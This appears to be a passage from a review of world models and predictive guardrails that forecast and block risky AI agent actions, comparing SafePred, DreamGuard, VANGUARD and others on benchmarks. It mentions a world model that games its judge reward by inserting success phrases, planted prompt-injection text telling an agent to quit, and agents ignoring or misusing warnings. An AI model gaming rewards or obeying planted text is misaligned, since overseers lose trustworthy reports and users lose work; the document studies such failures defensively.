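| VisualWebArena (test copies of websites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | Not feasible |

Backtracking did slightly better on the test copies, where the researchers could reset the site after each attempt, but nobody can reset a live shop after an agent has placed an order. To test whether the simulation helped, Gu and colleagues had the model score the candidate actions without it, and most of the gain disappeared.

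WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead still beat the agent without simulation, but by less. To simulate a second step, the model had to predict what the agent would do on a page that was itself only predicted, and it often added a helpful button that the predicted page did not contain. Every simulated future then looked fairly successful, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. Reviewing the snapshot step in the storage plan requires looking three steps ahead.

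### Accuracy with and without training

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both single predictions and long simulations in five text environments. They trained small language models on up to 160,000 recorded interactions from each environment. The table compares one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable general model from 2025 that had no special training for the task. The percentages are exact-match rates.

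| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude with three examples | Trained small model | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (calls to many online tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | Not tested |

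Training on the right records mattered more than general ability. Accuracy in the top two rows was near-perfect partly because, in ALFWorld and SciWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In the other environments, it had to infer hidden facts from the record, as a forecaster would in a real cloud account.

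The consistency ratio measures how reliable whole simulations are. An agent first does a task inside the world model, which generates every response. The researchers then replay the agent's actions in the real environment and divide their success rate by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulation succeed about as often as those made in the real environment. In the three environments with fixed rules, small errors did not usually ruin a long simulation.

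Some individual results were much worse than the averages. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, completed every TextWorld task in simulation, but only 69% of them when the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. When it worked in the real environment from the start, it completed 97%. A person who approved its plans because they had succeeded in simulation would have been wrong about three times in ten. The ratio also measures only whether the task succeeded, so it would not detect a plan that reached its goal but broke something else.

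WebShop had the lowest ratio because the world model could not predict which products a search would return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for an agent running on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This suggests that agents should carry out harmless lookups for real and simulate only the steps that change something. For example, the storage agent could list the snapshots in the account before it predicts the effects of a deletion, instead of having a model guess which snapshots exist.

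### The effect of limited training records

A world model learns from the actions in its training records, so it may predict badly for an agent that behaves differently. The main experiments by Li and colleagues used records from GPT-4o only. To test the effect of more varied records, they trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of four agents.

With the mixed records, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81, although neither model had seen runs by that agent. The average for the four agents outside the training mix rose from 0.83 to 0.91, largely because of GPT-4o-mini. The ratio for GPT-4.1 did not change, and the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Broader records helped most with the weak agent, whose actions strayed furthest from what a competent agent would do. Forecasts for this kind of agent especially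 matter to reviewers, because a plan that has gone wrong may contain steps that competent agents rarely take.

Li and colleagues also tried using forecasts before an action the agent couldn't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the agent first simulated the purchase. It then checked out if the world model predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. Allowing up to two checks raised GPT-4-turbo's success rate from 18% to 33%, and allowing up to four raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%.

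More checks did not always help. With a limit of 50 checks, the success rates fell back to 26% for GPT-4-turbo and 62% for Claude. Li and colleagues explain that repeated checks change the agent's record and push its behaviour away from what the world model learned. Repeated attempts also give the agent more chances to find a bad purchase that the model wrongly approves. Success here means buying the right product, so these results don't show whether the forecasts prevent harm.

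### Predictions across seven kinds of software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* covers a wider range of systems. The Qwen team trained two world models, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million interaction records. The records come from command lines, software engineering, web search, tool servers, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict responses from the records and studied specialist texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity.
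2. It learned to reason explicitly about the next state before predicting it, using 7,094 selected examples.
3. It practised on about 92,000 more records and received a reward for accurate predictions.

In the third stage, nine tenths of the reward came from scores given by a language model acting as a judge. The world model learned to raise these scores by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The researchers reduced this problem by basing the rest of the reward on fixed rules and by giving no credit for such phrases where an exact answer was required. Without these corrections, the model would have been unreliable as a safety check because it tended to predict success.

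The team's own benchmark has 2,170 prediction tasks, all taken from real runs by capable agents. GPT-5.2 scores each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and these scores are averaged and put on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 60 is an average grade and does not mean that 60% of the predictions were correct.

| Domain | Qwen-AgentWorld (397 billion) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
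|---|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | 68.2 | 70.1 | 54.9 |
| Web search | 37.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 |
| Command line | 57.7 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 | 66.3 | 64.1 |
| Web browser | 51.0 | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Desktop | 67.9 | 68.6 | 66.6 |
| **Average of all seven domains** | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 |

The winning model beat GPT-5.4 by less than half a point, and its developer designed the benchmark. The effect of the training is clearer, since the same model scored 54.7 before it. Training also raised the smaller model's average from 47.7 to 56.4.

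The breakdown by type of score matters more for safety. All three judges the team tried rated the world models' responses highest on format and consistency and lowest on factuality. The models were better at producing a response that looked right than one that stated the right facts, so a reviewer can't assume that a polished forecast is accurate.

At each step of the benchmark, the model receives the real record so far and predicts only the next response. The benchmark can therefore test whether a model keeps track of a long history, but not how much its errors would accumulate if it had to simulate many steps in a row.

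### Agents that lose track of the present state

A forecast also depends on what the agent believes about the current state. If the agent has forgotten that it deleted a volume, it can know exactly what deleting the volume's snapshot does and still not know that the snapshot is the last copy of the data.

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, measured how this picture drifts during long tasks. At every step, a program reads the agent's record and works out what state the agent appears to believe in. Another program reconstructs the true state from sources such as the database or the simulator. The error e is a weighted distance between the two, from 0 for a perfect match to 1, and the agent's fidelity is F = 1 − e. They also record whether each action is valid by itself, with L = 1 for valid and L = 0 for invalid. The difference between these measures is the *local–global gap*:

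gap = L − F

A large gap means the agent is taking valid actions while its overall picture is wrong. In GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, the gap reached 0.857 at the steps where agents drew intermediate conclusions. Since L can't exceed 1, average fidelity at those steps was at most 0.143. The error is the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences, so if the state consisted only of yes-or-no facts, at least 73% of it by weight would have been wrong.

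The exact figure depends on how the program infers the agent's beliefs, which the record doesn't show directly. But a gap this large is a strong reason not to treat a run of successful calls as evidence that an agent understands the situation. In the storage plan, for example, every call is valid, including the one that destroys the archive.

Song and Cai also found that agents' errors in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop were more clustered, and came in larger bursts, than in a statistical model where errors occur independently at the same average rate. Multiplying a fixed accuracy per step over a whole plan therefore describes these runs poorly.

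It was hard to tell in advance which runs would fail when trouble arose naturally. In the shop tasks, early warning signs scored only 0.616 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and knowing how hard the task was worked about as well. In a controlled puzzle, the amount of difficulty that the researchers added predicted collapse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.979. In household tasks, agents often corrected wrong beliefs quickly, but they also often lost correct ones, so an operator could not assume that a correct belief would last.

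### One-step accuracy and longer plans

One-step accuracy is easy to measure, but the model that scores highest on it is not always the best for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports one such case. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, a small world model that learns from images, and tested it in TwoRoom, a simulated arena where a planner uses the model to move a dot to a goal, through a door between two rooms if necessary.

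Singh compared three trained versions of the model, including the one its original developers released. The least accurate had about seven times the one-step error of the most accurate. When the goal was 25 frames away in a recorded run, the more accurate versions reached it more often. At 100 frames, the two most accurate versions left the dot farther from the goal, on average, than random movements did, and planning worked by far the best with the least accurate version. Success rates at this distance ranged from 14% to 80% across the versions, with a limit of 150 steps.

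This result is narrow because it comes from one very simple environment and three versions of an 18-million-parameter model that doesn't process language, and each result comes from a single training run. Singh also found that planning scores depend greatly on how the test is set up. On the same 50 episodes, changing only how the test defined the goal reduced the success rate of the developers' version from 84% to 8%. The experiment can't show that one-step accuracy is generally a bad guide to planning, but it does show that it can be one even in an environment with no chance events and no other people. Someone who wants to use a model for long plans therefore has to test it on long plans.

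Tests of larger models have given broadly similar results. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a benchmark from the PAN Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, tests models that predict video. All of them accumulated errors over long simulations, and realistic images alone did not make a model useful for planning. Only models whose simulations showed the meaningful results of an action helped a robot's planner much. Similarly, the futures that WebDreamer simulated in language remained believable after they had stopped being useful.

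The high consistency ratios in ALFWorld and TextWorld show that long simulations can work when the rules are fixed and the training records cover them well. A company's cloud account also has fixed rules, but its users do not follow them in the same way.

### Effects that pass through people

The last step of the storage plan is an email to the volume's owner. Its effect depends on whether the owner reads it, understands it and objects, and a test based on the next observation doesn't measure any of these. The Qwen team gives the example of an email tool that responds with "sent", which a world model can predict every time without predicting anything about the recipient.

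People often reply after the agent has finished, and those replies are missing from the records that world models learn from. Search results do reflect human behaviour, because they depend on what people have published recently. Every model in the Qwen benchmark scored lowest on web search. *World Reasoning Arena* includes the social world in its definition of what a world model should simulate, and mentions someone imagining whether an offer of help would bring gratitude, but its tests are about physical scenes and robots.

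Language models can also predict people's answers to surveys or the outcomes of real events, and researchers can score these predictions once the results are known. Such scores would be relevant to an agent's plans, but they don't directly measure how well a model can forecast the effect of one message. A model could correctly predict that 3% of volume owners will object to a deletion without identifying which ones. Survey questions also usually offer a few fixed answers, while the owner of an archive can forward the email to a lawyer, ignore it or move the data somewhere else.

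Forecasting events is a different skill from forecasting the effects of an action. A model may accurately predict which companies will face a tax audit, yet be unable to tell whether deleting a particular archive would cause a company to fail one. To score a prediction of an action's effects, researchers need to compare what happens with the action to what happens without it, but they can observe only one of the two.

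A randomized trial can solve this for actions that are safe to repeat. The company could warn half of its volume owners a week before a proposed deletion and the other half a day before, delete nothing until everyone has answered, and compare the number of objections. If a model had predicted the difference, that would be direct evidence that it can forecast the effect of the warning's timing. The company could not run such a trial on the deletions themselves without destroying data that people need.

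### What the tests leave out

Destructive outcomes are rare in ordinary records, and researchers often remove some of them. Gu and colleagues excluded failed interactions and potentially harmful data when they trained their own world model for WebDreamer. The Qwen team removed phone, browser and desktop runs affected by missing files or server errors, along with steps where nothing visibly changed. Removing such records can keep a model from learning to ignore the action and copy the previous screen, but it also leaves the model with fewer examples of actions that fail.

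Rare destructive outcomes barely affect an average score, so measuring risk recall requires a separate test with many destructive actions. The Qwen team suggests using world models where irreversible operations make real runs impractical, but without real runs there are no true results to compare the predictions with.

Unfamiliar systems are a second gap, although some skills carry over. When the Qwen team used only command-line records in a model's final stage of training, the model's score rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search. Software engineering tools, however, have a lot in common with a command line. Li and colleagues found that their ALFWorld model also coped with new rooms and layouts, but these followed the same household rules.

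StableToolBench better shows what happens when a model doesn't know how a tool responds. Li and colleagues tested seven general models on it, and none produced an exact match. On a looser measure of overlapping words, none scored above 14%, while the small model trained on records of such calls scored 79%. A general model would be in a similar position with a company's internal billing tool, which may have no public documentation.

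Indirect effects are the hardest to include in these tests, because designers can score predictions only of effects they observe. For example, deleting a former employee's account might return an empty response but stop a nightly backup. If the test checks only the response, a world model can get a perfect score without predicting the backup failure.

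## Trials of safety checks that act on predictions

A forecast can prevent harm only if it changes what an agent does. Several research groups have built guardrails that forecast the effects of each proposed action and warn or stop the agent, and they got mostly favourable results in their own tests. Other researchers studied how agents respond to forecasts and warnings, and found that even accurate ones often don't help.

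A reactive guardrail judges an action by what is already visible. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it can miss. An agent sets up a graphics program that needs a particular version of a shared driver, and later plans to install a newer version to train a model. Driver updates are routine, but this one would break the graphics program. A guardrail has to connect the update to the earlier setup to predict this.

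Reactive and predictive guardrails are hard to separate in practice, because many reactive ones also read the record of earlier steps. In the storage plan, a reactive guardrail with a record of the volume's deletion could flag the step that deletes the snapshot without forecasting anything.

### How SafePred turns a forecast into a decision

SafePred, the predictive guardrail by Chen and colleagues, supervises agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its world model is a language model with a long set of instructions. The system works in five steps:

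1. A language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The system adds a general rule that every action must serve the task.
2. For each proposed action, the world model receives the task, a text description of the screen, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven earlier steps.
3. It makes a short-term prediction of what will visibly change, such as a window opening or a file disappearing.
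4. It makes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance or stall the task, and whether it will create an obstacle that nobody can remove.
5. A fixed formula turns the rules that these outcomes would break into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the world model suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

At step 4 of the storage plan, the long-term prediction might be that no copy of the archive will remain. SafePred would then block the deletion if a rule protected last copies. But if the agent had deleted the volume more than seven steps earlier, the record that the world model receives would no longer include that deletion.

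The general rule lets SafePred guide an agent back to its task as well as block risky actions. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to indent some lines of code, but the screen contains planted text instructing it to stop working. When the agent proposes to give up, SafePred assigns the proposal a risk score of 0.8, because giving up obeys the planted text and abandons the task. It then directs the agent to continue indenting.

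SafePred makes a general statement about the task's future instead of simulating a chain of future screens. Chen and colleagues give two reasons. World models usually learn to predict only the next state, so their predictions drift when run for several steps. An attacker or a change in the environment can also introduce a risk at any later point, which a simulation of a few steps may not cover. The general statement avoids the drift, but it gives a reviewer no intermediate steps to check.

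### SafePred's results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP, a set of web tasks with *prompt injections* (instructions that an attacker plants in material the agent will read). The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. SafePred ran on Qwen3-Max, as did HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that checks actions against similar rules and gives feedback.

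| Protection | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules added to the agent's instructions | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred came first in every column. The comparison with HarmonyGuard matters most, because both used the same language model. Some of the improvement over the unguarded agent may come simply from having a second, more capable model give advice.

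These results are weaker evidence about foresight than about safety in general. Chen and colleagues classify every attack in WASP as a short-term risk and 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, such as writing insecure code or changing permissions in a way that causes trouble later. The unguarded agent already followed the rules in 41 of these 44 tasks, and SafePred raised this to all 44. The 35% completion rate that their table gives for the long-term tasks is actually the rate for all 100 tasks. The other scores imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent.

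When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction, both scores on these tasks fell back to about the unguarded agent's level. This suggests that the prediction contributed, although the difference in safety amounts to three tasks. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely represent delayed harm.

SafePred raised average token use per task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time. To reduce this overhead, Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the forecasts of larger ones. With this model, 94% of the OS-Harm runs followed the rules and 23% of the tasks were completed, so most of the gain in completion disappeared. The training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result is a weak test of how the small model would handle unfamiliar tasks.

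### Predicting a numerical state or a summary

Calling a large language model before every action is slow, so *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to convert the text of each step into a list of numbers. A small neural network combines these numbers into a running summary of fixed size, predicts how the summary will change after the proposed action, and produces two risk scores. One score estimates whether the action itself is hazardous, and the other whether the run is heading towards a hazard.

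The second score comes from a network trained on runs in which annotators had marked the first hazardous step. The network learns to give that step a score of 1. The targets for the three steps before it are 0.26, 0.51 and 1, in that order, and the target for earlier steps is 0. At run time, DreamGuard blocks an action if the immediate score is too high, and holds it if the combined evidence is too high. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds. DreamGuard cannot suggest a safer action.

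On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. It intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first hazardous action. The published detection and false alarm rates for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests they come from only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on other runs from SafetyDrift. With the same thresholds, the false alarm rate rose to 29.4% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injections.

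In a live test with simulated tools, an agent running on GPT-5.1 handled 9 of 48 unsafe cases safely without a guardrail and 35 with DreamGuard. It completed 49 of 52 harmless tasks without a guardrail and 47 with DreamGuard. With TS-Guard, the best reactive alternative, the agent handled 32 unsafe cases safely and also completed 47 harmless tasks.

JANUS, the training method by Xiong and colleagues, produces a guard model called VANGUARD. At each step, the model writes a short summary of how the rest of the run will probably go, then uses the summary to judge whether the run is safe. It learned from 75,180 examples in which language models simulated the agent and the tools, and GPT-5.5 supplied the labels. During training, a summary earned a reward partly for matching what happened next in the simulation and partly for leading to a correct judgement:

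reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to the actual future + λ × average score of the judgements

Xiong and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5. When they rewarded the model only for similarity, which trained it to describe the future faithfully, the agent completed 35% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 68% under the full method. The attack success rate also rose, from 5.4% to 8.9%.

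Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe tasks succeeded an average of 39.7% of the time without a guardrail and 7.1% with VANGUARD. The paper's headline gain of 15.9 percentage points is measured against the average of six other defences. The gain is 8.9 points against the best of the six, a general model, Qwen3-8B. Most of that comes from *LPS-Bench*, the test of planning in long tasks, where unsafe outcomes fell from 32.3% with Qwen3-8B to 7.5% with VANGUARD.

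Xiong and colleagues then tested how much better forecasts would improve VANGUARD's results. Giving it a summary of what really happened next reduced the LPS-Bench figure only from 7.5% to 5.3%. Training it without forecasts raised the figure to 21.1%, which is good evidence that the forecasts helped. However, the main results report the completion of harmless tasks only for AgentDojo, so they don't show how much useful work VANGUARD blocked on LPS-Bench.

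| Guardrail | What it predicts | Cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and the effect on the task, in words | 1.9 times the tokens and 3 times the time per task | Runs that followed the rules on OS-Harm rose from 87% to 99% |
| DreamGuard | A numerical summary after the action, and two risk scores | About 25 milliseconds per check | Unsafe cases handled safely rose from 19% to 73% |
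| VANGUARD (JANUS) | A summary of the rest of the run, in words | Two generated texts per step | Average success of attacks and unsafe tasks fell from 39.7% to 7.1% |

Two other designs place a check before the agent proposes an action. *SeerGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate phones, first screens the user's instruction for malicious intent. If the instruction passes, a world model forecasts the meaning and consequences of each tap or other action, including what the next screen will allow the user to do. This requires one forecast per action.

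*SafeMCP* (2026) also controls which tools the agent can use. Zhao and colleagues describe it as combining forecasts based on the environment with advance filtering of tools and immediate intervention. Removing a tool limits what the agent can do, so the filtering can protect against actions that the forecast misses. But SafeMCP still relies on a language model to look ahead, which Lin and colleagues criticize because it takes a lot of computation when repeated for every action.

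### Optional advice compared with a blocking gate

Tests of a complete guardrail don't show which part of it works, so Zhao and colleagues gave the same agents three levels of access to forecasts. In the first setting, the agent had no external forecast. In the advisory setting, it could request one and could ignore it. In the blocking setting, a gate checked each eligible action and returned risky ones to the agent for revision. The forecasts followed SafePred's approach, and the same language model usually served as both agent and predictor.

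One of their two environments was HarnessAudit, a set of office workflows with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. Each cell in this table gives the safety score followed by the completion score, both out of 100:

| Agent | No forecast | Advisory | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
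| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents, but it also reduced completion for three of them. Advice alone had no consistent effect. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Zhao and colleagues remeasured the Qwen agent's score without forecasts, as part of tests with other predictors, they got 77.4 and 78.8 instead of 76.8.

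The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks. Blocking raised Gemini's share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20.4% to 33.0%, but lowered GLM's from 28.3% to 21.2%. The other two agents also did slightly worse. One could not have predicted from the office results which agents would benefit in the household tasks.

Blocking increased token use because each rejected action led to a revision and another forecast. The average per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens in the office workflows (6.3 times the baseline) and from about 45,000 to 141,000 in the household tasks (3.2 times).

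The advisory setting failed partly because agents often didn't request forecasts. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one, and in the office workflows, agents requested one in 25% to 47% of runs. The office agents changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one was at most 20%.

Agents also treated reassuring forecasts as permission to proceed. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a violation of a rule about access to another case.

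### Risk recall at longer horizons

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. Seven models received the beginning of a recorded run and a proposed action, then predicted whether a particular step would be risky. Counting the proposed action as the first, that step could be as late as the sixth action in the office workflows and the third in the household tasks.

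Several models' risk recall fell sharply after the first action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. But Qwen-AgentWorld, the language model trained to predict software responses, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later step directly, and some models' recall recovered at later horizons in the household tasks.

The models also had to identify which rule a risky step would break. They were generally less accurate at this and had lower recall when given only general guidance or rules extracted from other tasks. So an operator who hasn't written a rule against deleting last copies can't rely on the forecaster to supply it.

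Simulating every intermediate step did not reliably help. In the office workflows, Qwen3.5-27B had higher accuracy but lower risk recall at the sixth action when it simulated the steps before it than when it judged that action directly. This gives some support to SafePred's decision to avoid long simulations.

The scoring may understate how useful long forecasts are in practice. Each label applies to one exact step. If a model predicts that an agent will publish private data at the third action and the agent does so at the fourth, the scoring counts a false alarm and a miss, though a gate could still have used the warning. The labels also depend on what the recorded agent did next. A model that correctly predicts the effects of an action may still fail to predict which of several later actions the agent will take.

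### What happened when researchers corrupted the forecasts

To find out whether agents used the content of forecasts, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the blocking guardrail in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, replaced it with filler of similar length, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole forecast. In a further test, they ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. These are some of the scores for the Qwen agent in the office workflows:

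| Feedback | Decision used by the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a copy | Based on the real result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety improved even when the explanation was about something unrelated. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions. That is a fair conclusion about the explanations, but four of the five alterations left the predictor's risk judgement in place, so the gate could still stop the same actions while the agent no longer learned why. The 10.5-point drop in completion suggests that the explanation had mainly helped the Qwen agent find an acceptable way to continue.

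The pattern also varied between agents. Unrelated text raised safety and lowered completion for Qwen and GLM, but lowered both for Gemini.

The reversed forecast produced the highest safety score in the table because it stopped the agent from doing much. Suppose that 95 of every 100 proposed actions are harmless and the predictor judges all 100 correctly. A normal gate lets the 95 harmless actions run and blocks the other five, while a reversed gate does the opposite. Under the reversed gate, the agent can't finish its work, but it also can't take many harmful actions, because they depend on earlier harmless ones. For example, it can't publish a confidential report if the gate stopped it from writing the report.

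The safety score subtracts points for violations, so an agent that does almost nothing loses almost no points. With a reversed forecast, Gemini scored 100 for safety but 4.7 for completion. The high safety scores are therefore not evidence that wrong forecasts prevent harm, and a guardrail's safety score is hard to interpret without its completion score.

Replacing the forecasts with real results from a copy of the environment did not remove the problem either. Safety was slightly worse than with normal forecasts for Qwen and GLM, but Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion also rose slightly. Each test covered only the next action, so an agent could still break a rule later.

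An agent can take an unsafe action even after a correct warning. In one household run, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off first. The simulator didn't allow the strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor's output still included the live strip, but gave the action a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail therefore let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

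### Agents with an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed prediction errors by giving nine models that handle text and images a copy of the environment in which to try out actions. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can become stuck.

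Access to an exact simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two by one or two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in 99.6% of tasks, and its success rate fell the most, from 35% to 27%. Three other models used it in more than half of the tasks, and the remaining five, including GPT-5, used it in 7% to 27%. However, GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake when it had access to the simulator.

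Requiring agents to simulate each action before taking it worsened the average result in all four tasks. Qian and colleagues report that agents got stuck in loops, kept changing their plans or misinterpreted the simulator's output. Agents often used the simulator to confirm an action they had already chosen instead of comparing alternatives. A language model sorted these failures into categories, so the exact share of each is uncertain.

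A simpler possible cause is that the published procedure counts simulated actions towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left. Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, but they may have made more calls because their tasks were harder. Although the results measure success rather than harm, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, they show that an accurate forecast is not enough by itself.

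### Accurate warnings that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied warnings of ordinary failures, such as wrong answers. They trained a small language model, called a critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it would rate a random example from a failing run as more likely to fail than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Chance would give 0.5.

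When the critic predicted failure with enough confidence, the system responded in one of two ways. It either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. Vasudev and colleagues tested both, with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. This table shows success rates without intervention and with the best of the four combinations:

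| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the effect ranged from no change for GLM to a loss of about 26 points for MiniMax. MiniMax lost even more on GAIA, although that test had only 30 tasks. Intervention helped only in ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

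Vasudev and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between recovery and disruption. An intervention may rescue a run that would have failed, or ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where d is the rate at which the intervention disrupts runs that would have succeeded and r is the rate at which it recovers runs that would have failed. For MiniMax, disruption was 7.3 times as common as recovery, so the threshold is about 88%. An agent that fails only a third of the time is far below that. A more accurate critic wouldn't solve this if the agent handles corrections badly. Vasudev and colleagues estimate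 that even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 points.

One proposal is to measure the trade-off in a pilot of 50 tasks before deployment. The operator runs the same tasks with and without intervention, then counts the rescued and ruined runs. In an ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, 89% of runs failed without intervention (p). Intervention rescued 12% of those runs (r) and ruined 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, intervention helps only when more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. The best method gained 4.7 points in the pilot, and the full test of 202 tasks also showed a small improvement.

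The pilot can detect a large loss with little effort, but it can't measure both rates precisely. With a success rate of about 11%, each run of 50 tasks would produce only five or six successes, so the estimate of d depends on a few cases. The pilot would be even less suited to measuring rare harm, because 50 ordinary storage tasks might not include any that destroy data.

The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. Let p be the share of plans that would cause harm, and let k be the number of completed tasks worth giving up to prevent one harm. A safety check is worthwhile if p × r × k is greater than (1 − p) × d. If 1% of storage plans would destroy data, and a guardrail stops half of these but ruins a tenth of the harmless ones, k has to be at least 20. Saving the finance archive would easily be worth 20 completed tasks, but saving an old log file might not be.

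High accuracy can also be misleading, because a critic may recognize hard tasks without detecting that anything has gone wrong in the current run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore examines how well monitors separate successful and failed runs when the model and the task are the same. The critic built by Vasudev and colleagues may have this problem, because its 1,372 test examples came from only 21 tasks.

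*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers fixes the failure. One possible response is to interrupt the agent and correct it. Another is to abandon an unpromising run and start again. The work on task difficulty cites a system that does this, which reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a false alarm rate of 5%. Restarting is safe only if the abandoned run has not changed anything outside the test environment.

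### Why the trials disagree

The most favourable results come from the guardrails' developers, who also chose the benchmarks and set up the competing systems. Chen and colleagues extracted SafePred's rules from the papers that introduced OS-Harm and WASP, so the guardrail had a description of the kinds of harm being tested. A company deploying an agent has no equivalent description of the harms that agent will cause.

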